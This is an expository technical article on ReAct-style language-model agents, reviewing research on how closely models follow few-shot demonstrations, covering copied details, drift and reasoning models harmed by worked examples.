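# ReAct-style language-model agents and their uneven adherence to few-shot demonstrations

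## The loop of thought, action and observation

A ReAct-style agent is a language model that alternates written reasoning with commands to outside tools, reading the result of each command before it continues. The name, which joins "reasoning" and "acting", comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which got a model to work this way by placing a few worked examples in its input before each new task. Developers have since built agents on this pattern that search the web, write software and handle customers' orders. Models follow the worked examples unevenly. In some runs they reproduce the demonstrated steps exactly, while in others they carry over details that belonged only to the example or skip steps that the prompt's writer thought essential.

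### What a language model does with a prompt

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The starting text is called the prompt. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The model's input at each step therefore includes everything it has written so far.

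The picking is usually random, and developers control how random. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If there are two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is known as greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same prompt can choose different tokens at some point, and they then continue from different texts. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* describes model output as non-deterministic for practical purposes.

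Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. A prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing those weights. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most likely continuation is a French translation of the fourth. This is called in-context learning, and each worked example in the prompt is a demonstration (or "few-shot example"). In-context learning has no built-in way to distinguish the features of a demonstration that its author cared about from the rest. The three translated sentences may also share a topic, length and punctuation style, and any of these can make a similar continuation more probable.

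A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. The program reads the model's output, executes any command in it and feeds the result back to the model. A tool might be a search engine, a calculator or a company's order database.

### ReAct as a policy over a growing context

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent in an environment. At step $t$ the agent has a context, the record of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far:

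$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action $a_t$ given the context $c_t$. Ordinarily, the actions come from a set $\mathcal{A}$ that the environment can execute, such as a search or a click. However, the right action may depend on a good deal of unstated inference. In one example from the ReAct paper, an agent that cannot write out its reasoning keeps trying to use a pepper shaker at a sink, although the context already shows that the sink contains no pepper shaker.

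ReAct enlarges the action space to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action drawn from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It leaves the environment as it was and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought can affect later steps only as text in the model's next input. The definition doesn't require the next action to agree with the thought, so any agreement has to come from the model's probabilities.

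Yao and colleagues illustrate this route in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which the agent does household chores by typing commands. One run failed after a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the run succeeded. This is a single case, and the hints presumably helped, but the person edited only the thoughts, and the agent's actions changed with them.

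Since $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, learning a policy over it from scratch would be very hard. Yao and colleagues instead relied on what a large model had already learned from text. They gave demonstrations to PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. Each demonstration was a trajectory, the complete record of thoughts, actions and observations in one run. People wrote the demonstrations by solving a task and typing their thoughts above the actions they took. The paper reports no special effort in choosing the format or the examples.

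How often thoughts appear depends on the task. In the demonstrations for two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER, a thought comes before every action, a pattern Yao and colleagues call dense. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the agent must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to do either. The prompts held six demonstrations for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more didn't help. The agent had three commands. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page did not exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page containing that string, and `finish[answer]` ended the run.

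These demonstrations vary in length and in the steps they take. A question about the elevation of a region takes five thoughts to answer, and one about the namesake of a cartoon character takes three. In a third, the search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page, and the next step is to choose a film of that name from the suggested titles. A reader would infer a general method of planning, searching, reading, and trying another query if the first one fails. The prompt doesn't specify how literally a model should take any given step.

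In ALFWorld, where tasks can require more than 50 steps, the demonstrations include thoughts only where they seemed useful, such as when a subgoal is complete or the agent has to guess where a lamp might be. The model determines when to generate the next thought. If every demonstrated action follows a thought, an action without one is clearly a departure from the demonstrations, but there is no such standard when thoughts are sparse, so an evaluator who wants to count missing thoughts has to add their own rule.

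### The loop as a program

Stripped of detail, the program around the model is short:

```
context = instructions + demonstrations + question
repeat at most N times:
    text = generate(context), stopping at "Observation:"
    action, argument = parse(text)
    if action is finish:
        return argument
    result = execute(action, argument)
    context = context + text + "Observation: " + result
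return "no answer"
```

In every demonstration, an observation follows each action, so after writing an action the model is most likely to continue with a made-up observation. The program has to stop generation at that point and insert the real result. The *create_react_agent* function in LangChain, a popular open-source library, adds "Observation:" as a stop signal by default to prevent this.

Parsing can also fail. As *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the method, the program searches the output for a command in a specific syntax, runs the matching function and appends the result, until the model issues `finish` or the run hits its limit. If the model instead writes "I will look up the architect now", the parser finds no command, even though a human reader would understand the intention. The developer has to choose whether to end the run in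 such cases or feed back an error message as the observation.

Suppose the question is in which country the architect of the (invented) Marrow Street Library was born. A good run might go like this.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the library's architect, then the architect's country of birth. | `search[Marrow Street Library]` | The Marrow Street Library is a public library. Ilse Brandt designed it in 1931. |
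| 2 | The architect is Ilse Brandt. I need to find where Brandt was born. | `search[Ilse Brandt]` | Ilse Brandt (born 1894 in Bergen) was an architect and teacher. |
| 3 | Bergen is in Norway, so the answer is Norway. | `finish[Norway]` | None; the program returns the answer. |

At the first step, the model's context contains only the demonstrations and the question. At the second, it also contains the model's first thought, its first command and the sentence about Brandt. The claim "Bergen is in Norway" in the third step comes from the model's weights, since no tool returned it, and Germany and the Netherlands also have towns called Bergen. Someone who wrote demonstrations in which every fact came from a search would count this step as a lapse. Someone who included thoughts like "x is not y, so z must be", as Yao and colleagues did, would probably accept it.

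The limit $N$ rarely mattered in the original experiments. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used all the steps.

### The original results

PaLM-540B's 2022 scores on the two question-answering benchmarks are dated, but later work on demonstrations still starts from them. HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

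| What the demonstrations contained | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only (chain-of-thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority vote over 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions and observations only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts, actions and observations (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, vote if it returns no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
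| Vote first, ReAct if the vote is weak | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored higher than chain-of-thought on FEVER but lower on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues explain that true and false claims in FEVER may differ only in a small detail, so retrieving the actual text helps. Adding thoughts to actions improved scores by only about two points on each benchmark. Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought gave the best results, which suggests that each method got some questions right that the other got wrong.

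Thoughts helped much more on the longer tasks. On 134 unseen ALFWorld games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions only and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, ReAct with a single demonstration succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 29.1% for an agent trained to imitate 1,012 human trajectories. Expert humans succeeded 59.6% of the time.

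For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote three demonstrations per task type and formed six prompts from ordered pairs of them. Success ranged from 48% to 71% across the six, with a mean of 57%. The paper describes ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, which is true in the sense that the worst ReAct prompt still beat the best prompt without thoughts, and the relative gain from thoughts ran from 33% to 90% over the six paired comparisons. But the 23-point range matters to a developer, who usually writes only one prompt, and it arose between demonstrations that the same people wrote for the same tasks. With 134 games, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about four points, so the small number of games is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The 71% is also the best of six results on the same games used for scoring, so 57% is the fairer estimate of how well one prompt would do.

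The content of the thoughts also mattered. Yao and colleagues rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld demonstrations to cover only the current goal and subgoal, leaving out when a subgoal was complete and where an object was likely to be. They kept the actions the same. The best result fell from 71% to 53% and the mean from 57% to 48%.

The choice of model also affected the results. Replacing PaLM with GPT-3 raised success on ALFWorld from 70.9% to 78.4%, even with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. The paper suggests that GPT-3's training to follow human instructions may be the cause. However, the paper's accompanying code page, *ReAct Prompting*, gives results for all four benchmarks, and GPT-3 scores lower than PaLM on FEVER (54 against 62.2) and WebShop (35.8 against 40). Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with ReAct prompts than with any simpler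 kind, though fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories reversed that. Apparently a model has to be fairly capable to learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of demonstrations.

Yao and colleagues also read HotpotQA trajectories by hand to learn how runs go wrong, which can't be determined from scores alone. They labelled 100 trajectories from ReAct and 100 from chain-of-thought, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers in each set.

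| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including failure to get out of repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

These are shares of each method's failures, so they don't compare how often each method failed. Access to Wikipedia eliminated invented material as a cause of failure for ReAct in this sample, and ReAct's correct answers also relied on invented material less often (6% against 14%). Reasoning errors became the largest category instead. In one frequent pattern, the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, and they also blamed the format, because having to interleave thoughts, actions and observations left the model less freedom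 in how it reasoned. If they're right, keeping strictly to the demonstrated structure can make reasoning worse. The table can't confirm this, because the two methods differ in more than their format.

### How the loop looks in 2026

Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, still call ReAct the most widely used paradigm for agent tasks, but their notation shows a looser form of it that doesn't require a separate thought. At turn $k$, the model has a history $h_k$ and produces an output $u_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)$, which may be a message to a user, a tool call or the completion of the task. The model then receives feedback $o_{k+1}$, and both the output and the feedback are appended to the history.

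The largest change is in how the model issues a command. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced native tool calling, with models fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a tool and to answer with structured data naming the function and its arguments. Simon Willison, in a blog note on the announcement titled *OpenAI*, called it in effect an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, describes the familiar loop, in which the developer's program sends a request with a list of tools, receives a call, executes it, sends the result back and receives either a final answer or more calls.

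However, demonstrations no longer have to show the model what a command looks like, as they did in 2022. The prompt now lists the tools in a syntax the model was trained on, and an optional strict mode makes calls reliably match the declared schema (the permitted arguments and their types). *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the older practice of explaining tools in prose and hoping for well-formed commands as fragile. One reply can also contain several calls or none, so actions and observations no longer alternate one for one by default.

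LangChain's software has made the same shift. Its text-based ReAct function, the one with the stop signal, now carries a warning that it is poorly suited to production. In a newer library, LangChain reused the function's name for a loop that runs as long as the model's replies contain native tool calls. It has since deprecated that version in favour of a more general one. Some research still uses text formats. In *ToolSelf* (2026), the agent writes its thinking, its calls and the tools' responses inside labelled tags, and ends each run by calling a tool named "terminate".

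Developers now also train models to produce thoughts. These reasoning models learn, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), to reason at length before they answer or act. *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces a question about sales revenue that requires a calculator and then a database. Without thinking between calls, the model reasons once at the start, then makes both calls and answers. With thinking between calls, it reasons again after each result, much like the dense thoughts of 2022. Both traces end in the same answer, so the example shows where the reasoning occurs but not whether it helps.

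In other cases the pattern looks more like sparse thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, some turns contain thinking and others don't, so developers should not write software that expects it in every turn. Anthropic also describes a "think" tool, which lets the model add a reasoning step in the middle of a chain of tool calls. This is quite close to the original definition of a thought as an action that does not change the environment.

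Because training supplies both the syntax and the reasoning, written instructions often replace demonstrations. Even LangChain's old text-based function had a sample prompt that described the thought–action–observation format in words, with no solved example. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, now filed under the company's legacy interfaces, advises developers to try a prompt without examples first and to make sure any examples they add closely match the instructions, since discrepancies may produce poor results. The company's function-calling guide recommends examples for recurring failures but adds that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models.

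Anthropic is more positive about examples. In older documentation, it recommended three to five and promised better performance with more. In *Prompting best practices*, it still counts them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and tells developers to vary them enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Both companies' advice comes from experience with their own models rather than experimental evidence, but both treat demonstrations as potentially misleading, which was hardly a concern in the original paper.

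### What counts as adherence

Adherence is how closely a run follows what the prompt demonstrates or requires. It has at least three aspects, and a run can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the library trajectory above is a demonstration, and the new question asks where a certain theatre's architect was born.

Adherence in form concerns the layout of the reply. A model that writes "Let me search for the theatre" without the bracketed command has departed from the form, even if its plan is sound. Adherence in procedure concerns which steps occur and in what order. A model that goes straight to `finish[Austria]` because its training happened to cover the architect has skipped steps of the procedure, though it has kept the form. Its answer may well be correct, and an exact-match score like the one for HotpotQA would then not show the departure. Adherence in content concerns particulars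 such as names, values and wording. Closer adherence of this kind is usually worse. A model that searches for Ilse Brandt while answering a question about the theatre has followed the demonstration too closely. One exception is a legal notice that an agent must repeat word for word.

Kong and colleagues trained a small model on ALFWorld alone and then tested it on simulated customer service. In 94.3% of the outputs in which the model asked the customer for something, it also issued a tool call before the customer could reply. In one run it asked for a user ID and immediately looked up an account with the sample ID from the tool's description. The call was well formed, but the model made it too early and took the ID from the wrong place. They trained a second model on mathematics with a code interpreter. After training, it made all the necessary look-ups in 67.5% of the relevant retail runs,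 up from 54.5%, but it also mixed messages and tool calls in one turn more often. Kong and colleagues conclude that good query sequences and compliance with the turn protocol are different properties.

Drift and run-to-run variation describe when an agent departs from the procedure. Let $x_{i,t}$ equal 1 if step $t$ of run $i$ keeps to the procedure, and 0 otherwise. Drift is a loss of adherence over the course of a single run, so the average of $x_{i,t}$ over many runs falls as $t$ grows. One plausible cause is the growing context. Each cycle adds text, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the early constraints then compete with a long and noisy history. Run-to-run variation is a difference between runs of the same agent on the same input. An agent that skips the same check at the same step in all ten runs has no variation in that respect and may have no drift, but its adherence is still poor.

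Long runs are also more likely to include a departure from the procedure even without drift. If each step independently follows the procedure with probability 0.98, only $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of 20-step runs follow it throughout. Counting failed long runs is therefore not enough to establish drift, which requires showing that late steps go wrong at a higher rate than early ones. The spread from 48% to 71% on ALFWorld is a separate matter. Those runs used greedy decoding, and the variation was in the six prompts, which contained different pairs of demonstrations or the same pair in a different order.

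## What the model copies from the demonstrations

A demonstration can convey a format, a type of task, a strategy and particular values. In the Marrow Street Library trajectory, the type of task is a question that describes a person without naming them, and the strategy is to find the name, then search for the person.

Which of these a model picks up depends on how in-context learning works, and researchers have several accounts of it. One is that it is a kind of temporary training. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to make the right answers more probable. Some theorists argue that a model reading examples computes something equivalent while its weights stay fixed. Another account is that the model forms a compact code for the task. If a prompt pairs fruits with their colours, such as "apple" with "red", researchers can extract a "task vector"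 from the model's internal state at the last token, and this vector encodes the mapping from fruit to colour. A more modest account is approximate retrieval, in which the model finds the example most like the new task and adapts it without working out a general rule.

Work from 2022 by Sewon Min and colleagues suggests that the format of demonstrations matters more than whether their labels are correct, as Xing, Lin and Lieberman summarise it in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026). Labels are the answers in a classification task, such as "positive" for a film review, so a demonstration can apparently be useful even if its answer is wrong. Presumably the model can already classify reviews, and the demonstrations mainly show it which task to do and how to lay out the reply. Agents may be different, because the "answers" in their demonstrations are commands that may be new to the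 model.

If an agent's model infers the task, a demonstration of a closely related task should still help, and swapping one object's name for another should make little difference. If the model adapts the nearest example, both changes should hurt performance.

### Rewriting the ReAct demonstrations

ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct paper, is a good test of this because its six types of task share most of their commands. The agent has to put an object somewhere, sometimes after cleaning, heating or cooling it, or examine an object under a lamp, or put two objects in the same place. Yao and colleagues always gave the agent two demonstrations of the same type as its task. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) rewrote the demonstrations and left the game, tasks and program unchanged. *Do Think Tags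 Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extends that study to WebShop and another version of GPT-4, and is the source of the figures here.

They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on 134 games. To save money, they ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, ten of each type. The temperature was 0 throughout. Claude needed an added instruction to write only actions.

In one group of changes, the researchers altered the thoughts. They combined all the thoughts in a demonstration into one long thought at the start and removed details that the agent could not yet know, so "Now I find a spraybottle (2)" became "Once I find a spraybottle". They then made a generic version, referring only to "the object" and "the desired location". The placebo version replaced every thought with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another version reversed the order of the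 sentences within each thought. In the last two, the agent in the demonstration tried two impossible actions and the game returned "Nothing happens", either with or without a thought explaining why.

| Demonstrations (ALFWorld success, %) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
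| Actions only, no thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | not reported | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts at the start, generic | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Two failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Two failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

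Moving the thoughts to the front raised the score of every GPT model, by 19 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude's score fell, but by only four games out of 60. So interleaving thoughts with actions did not clearly help any of these models and often lowered their scores.

Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but their table supports this conclusion less well. Placebo thoughts did not hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, but they cut Claude's success from 56.6% to 30%, and Claude had done best with the original demonstrations. The rows with failed actions are also hard to interpret. The paper's example prompt for "two failed actions" contains no thoughts in its demonstration, so the right comparison is with the actions-only row. By that comparison, the failed actions lowered the newer GPT-4's success from 70% to 60%, though they still helped GPT-3.5-Turbo.

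Differences of less than about ten points in this table mean little. With 60 games and a success rate near one half, a 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. The intervals printed in the paper match a sample of 100 games for every model, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. The baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct is 44.7% in the 2024 version of the paper and 50.7% in the 2025 version, but that model's other figures are the same in both.

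The models copied the form of the steps most reliably. According to Bhambri and colleagues, they wrote no thoughts if the demonstrations had none. In one run with the generic demonstrations, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It wrote that it needed to find "the object" and put it on "the desired location", copying the demonstration word for word, but still completed the task with the right pencil.

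The other group of changes made the demonstrations less like the task.

| Demonstrations (ALFWorld success, %) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, pointless repeated steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
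| Shortest possible solution, no searching | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One demonstration of each of the six types | 32.0 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last row shows the study's main result. When both demonstrations came from another task type, no model succeeded in more than 6.6% of games, even though the task types share up to 80% of their actions. With the thoughts moved to the front, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate still fell from 46.6% with matching demonstrations to 28.3% with one mismatched demonstration and 10.4% with two.

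On WebShop, the team changed only the placement and content of the thoughts. They used 500 shopping instructions for most models and 50 for GPT-4 and Claude. No model scored above 8% under any condition in the main results, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 40%. Scores this close to zero show little about how changing the thoughts affects performance. For example, GPT-4's scores of 4% and 8% represent two and four successes out of 50.

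Bhambri and colleagues suggest that drawing the instructions at random removed any resemblance the original ones had to the demonstrations. They may be right, but Yao and colleagues used a single demonstration for all their instructions, and it can't have closely resembled most of them.

### How far the results support "approximate retrieval"

Bhambri and colleagues infer that the models were doing approximate retrieval from the prompt and had no real ability to reason or plan. The collapse in the last row is large, but two of the most striking figures have other possible explanations.

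The synonym test replaced 36 names, such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", which should make little difference to a model that understands the words. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. But the demonstration printed in the paper's appendix contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", apparently because a find-and-replace changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" inside the word "open". "Potato" likewise became "saucepanato". If the models received this text, their demonstration had a nonsense verb in place of an essential command. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have copied the verb and been unable to open anything. Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only a few points, so they apparently recovered the right command. The result would then be some evidence of literal copying in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not a clean test of synonyms.

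The mismatched demonstrations have a related problem. The GPT prompts consisted of a one-line introduction, the demonstrations and the task, with no list of commands. The model could therefore learn which commands the game accepts only from the demonstrations. For heating tasks, both came from plain "put" tasks, in which nobody heats anything. For "put" tasks, they came from examining tasks, in which the agent never puts an object down. In five of the six pairings, the demonstrations leave out a command that the task requires. A capable planner who had never seen the game would have struggled too. In one printed run, the agent found the pencil but could not work out how to place it on the shelf, and eventually remarked that no household members were available to help. (An agent with the original demonstrations also got stuck at the shelf.)

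Two smaller tests avoid this problem. In one, the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere, and GPT-3.5-Instruct had to do the same with two. The demonstrations included every command it needed, and it only had to repeat the procedure, yet its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the demonstrations showed how to heat an object and put it away, and the model had to put one away without heating it. Its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. These tests used a single older model and a few games each, but they are better evidence of a failure to generalise than the main result.

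Other rows of the table don't fit a retrieval account well. GPT-4's success roughly doubled with demonstrations that go straight to the object, but a model that simply replayed the nearest example should have been unable to search after seeing them. When just one of the two demonstrations was of another type, only GPT-3.5-Instruct had a large loss, although the paper describes the loss as significant. For the other models, one good match was usually enough. Scores also hardly changed with six demonstrations, one per type. In that test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the matching demonstration came directly before the task.

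Demonstrations that closely match the task aren't sufficient for success. In *Reflecting with Two Voices*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B two ReAct demonstrations for each ALFWorld task type, and it succeeded in at most 1.49% of games. The same model reached 37.3% with their own method, which uses no demonstrations and instead has the model maintain an overall plan, score its progress and revise the plan when it gets stuck. Adding expert demonstrations to that method raised its success rate by three or four percentage points.

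The safest conclusion is that, in one household game, models from 2024 and earlier usually needed at least one demonstration of the right task type and copied the structure of its steps very closely. We can't tell from success rates alone how the models chose their actions.

### Copying too much

Engineers building real agents have met the opposite problem, where the model takes too much from a relevant demonstration. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes a ReAct agent built to help engineers at the chipmaker Infineon find out why devices fail. The agent searches a database of earlier analysis jobs, each with an ID. In early tests, the prompt contained sample ReAct loops, and the models often copied irrelevant details from them, including job IDs, which corrupted the results. The team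 removed the samples and found that clear instructions with some background on the field worked more reliably.

Dobrovsky and colleagues give no figures for this, and their models (Mixtral and Llama 3) are now old. But the small model that Kong and colleagues trained made much the same mistake when it looked up a customer using the sample ID in a tool's description. Sample IDs are especially easy to copy by mistake because they have exactly the form the agent needs at that point, and nothing in their digits shows that they belong to another case.

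Xing and colleagues found a small but clear example with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, which they asked to edit presentations in Google Slides. In two tasks, the demonstration contained coordinates or colours that did not match the request. The model solved both tasks in all three attempts without a demonstration, but failed every time when given one in any of four formats.

A model can also copy a whole procedure into a situation where it doesn't apply. Many recent agents have a "skill memory", a store of procedures that a program has extracted from successful runs. Before a new task, the program retrieves the most similar procedures and places them in the prompt, where they serve much the same purpose as demonstrations. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, looked at cases where the retrieved procedure resembles the task but calls for the wrong tool. They measured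 the model's preference at the first token of its next action:

$$m_{\text{wrong}} = \max_{y \in \text{wrong}} z_y - \max_{y \in \text{control}} z_y$$

Here $z_y$ is the model's score for token $y$. The "wrong" tokens begin the names of similar but incorrect tools, and the "control" tokens begin the correct tool's name or a refusal to call any tool. A positive margin means the model prefers a wrong tool.

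The wrong token's margin over the best alternative was 7.31 with no procedures in the prompt and 10.71 with two. At temperature 1, that increase of 3.4 multiplies the wrong token's odds relative to the best alternative by about 30. But a margin of 7.31 is already overwhelming, so in the average case the model would have chosen the wrong tool even without the procedures. The procedures made it more confident in a mistake, but we can't tell from the margin alone how many correct choices they turned into incorrect ones.

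Lin and colleagues then added fields to each procedure stating when it applies, which signs mean the agent shouldn't use it, what to avoid and how to recover from an error. The margin dropped to 2.26. Some of that drop may come from a longer prompt, since padding of the same length also lowered the margin, though only to between 5 and 7. When the researchers left the new fields in the prompt but blocked an 8-billion-parameter model's attention to them, its preference for wrong tools rose again by 3.45, so the model was using them.

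Skill memory improved average results even without the warnings. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, plain procedures raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.5% to 66.1%, and procedures with warnings raised it to 76.2%. A much larger Qwen model went from 35.1% to 53.0% with plain procedures and 54.8% with warnings. But plain procedures can do harm in particular situations. On a function-calling benchmark, they slightly raised the larger model's overall accuracy but lowered it from 44.5% to 40.0% on requests that lacked a necessary parameter, where an agent shouldn't proceed as it did last time.

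### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Demonstrations can also make a model reason worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found some experimental support for OpenAI's warning that examples may hurt its reasoning models. They tested five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, a program searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put them in the prompt, with long reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1.

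Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one demonstration and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5% with one and 4 to 8% with three. Poor demonstrations can't easily explain this, since they came from R1, a stronger model than those tested. Two of the five models had learned to reason from R1's output. If reading examples worked like a little extra training, these two should have been in an ideal position to benefit, so the result is hard to reconcile with the gradient-descent account, at least in its simple form.

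To locate the damage, Wang and colleagues split the process in two. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning, $y$ its answer and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations:

$$p(y, z \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = p(z \mid x, \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, z, \mathcal{D})$$

The demonstrations can distort the reasoning, the answer or both. In one test, the model reasoned with the demonstrations in view, then answered with only the question and its own reasoning in view. Its accuracy was higher than when the demonstrations stayed in view throughout, but lower than when it never saw any. So some of the harm occurs during the reasoning and some when the model answers.

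Wang and colleagues describe two ways the reasoning goes wrong. Sometimes the model treats a similar question as the same question. One target problem concerned numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 and divisible by 22, while the demonstration used the same digits to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The model copied the demonstration's idea of two groups that each sum to about 18, and declared that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. This is true, because the eight digits total 36, divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and only a difference of zero is possible. But the model copied the claim without deriving it, which will usually lead to errors.

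In other cases, the model does not use the part of the demonstration that would have helped. One problem was to find ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The demonstration showed how to turn an abstract rule into an explicit list of forbidden patterns. The model skipped this step and solved an easier problem in which no two chosen chairs may be adjacent.

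Their remedy has the model compare the two questions, write down which techniques carry over, and then solve the target without access to the demonstration's reasoning. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 48.0% on AIME, and GPT-4.1 from 34.0% to 48.0%. But much of the gain may come from the extra computation. The smaller model scored 46.7% when it answered each question three times and took a majority vote. AIME has 30 questions and the researchers ran each test five times, so the remaining difference is two answers out of 150.

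A model's own reasoning can also interfere with its learning from the demonstrations. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to infer a rule, such as a transformation of a grid, from pairs of inputs and outputs. The demonstrations contained no reasoning. Models told to reason first did worse than models that answered directly, by 5.1 percentage points on average, and models told to use a ReAct-style format did worse by 8.0 points.

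Zheng and colleagues suspected that the text between the demonstrations and the answer weakened the demonstrations' effect. To separate the effect of that text's length from that of its content, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew from about 150 to 1,200 tokens. When they placed reasoning that a model had already written before the demonstrations, so that the answer came straight after them, accuracy improved substantially, though not to the level of direct answering. On two of the benchmarks, filler reduced accuracy less than reasoning did, so some of the harm must come from the reasoning's content. The models often stated the wrong rule. On one benchmark they both inferred and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right, which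 suggests that they could sometimes follow a pattern they couldn't put into words.

Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models used about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, and did no better. In an agent loop, every thought and observation likewise pushes the demonstrations further from the model's next output. However, the study did not test agents with tools, and its rule-guessing puzzles depend on demonstrations far more than most agent tasks do.

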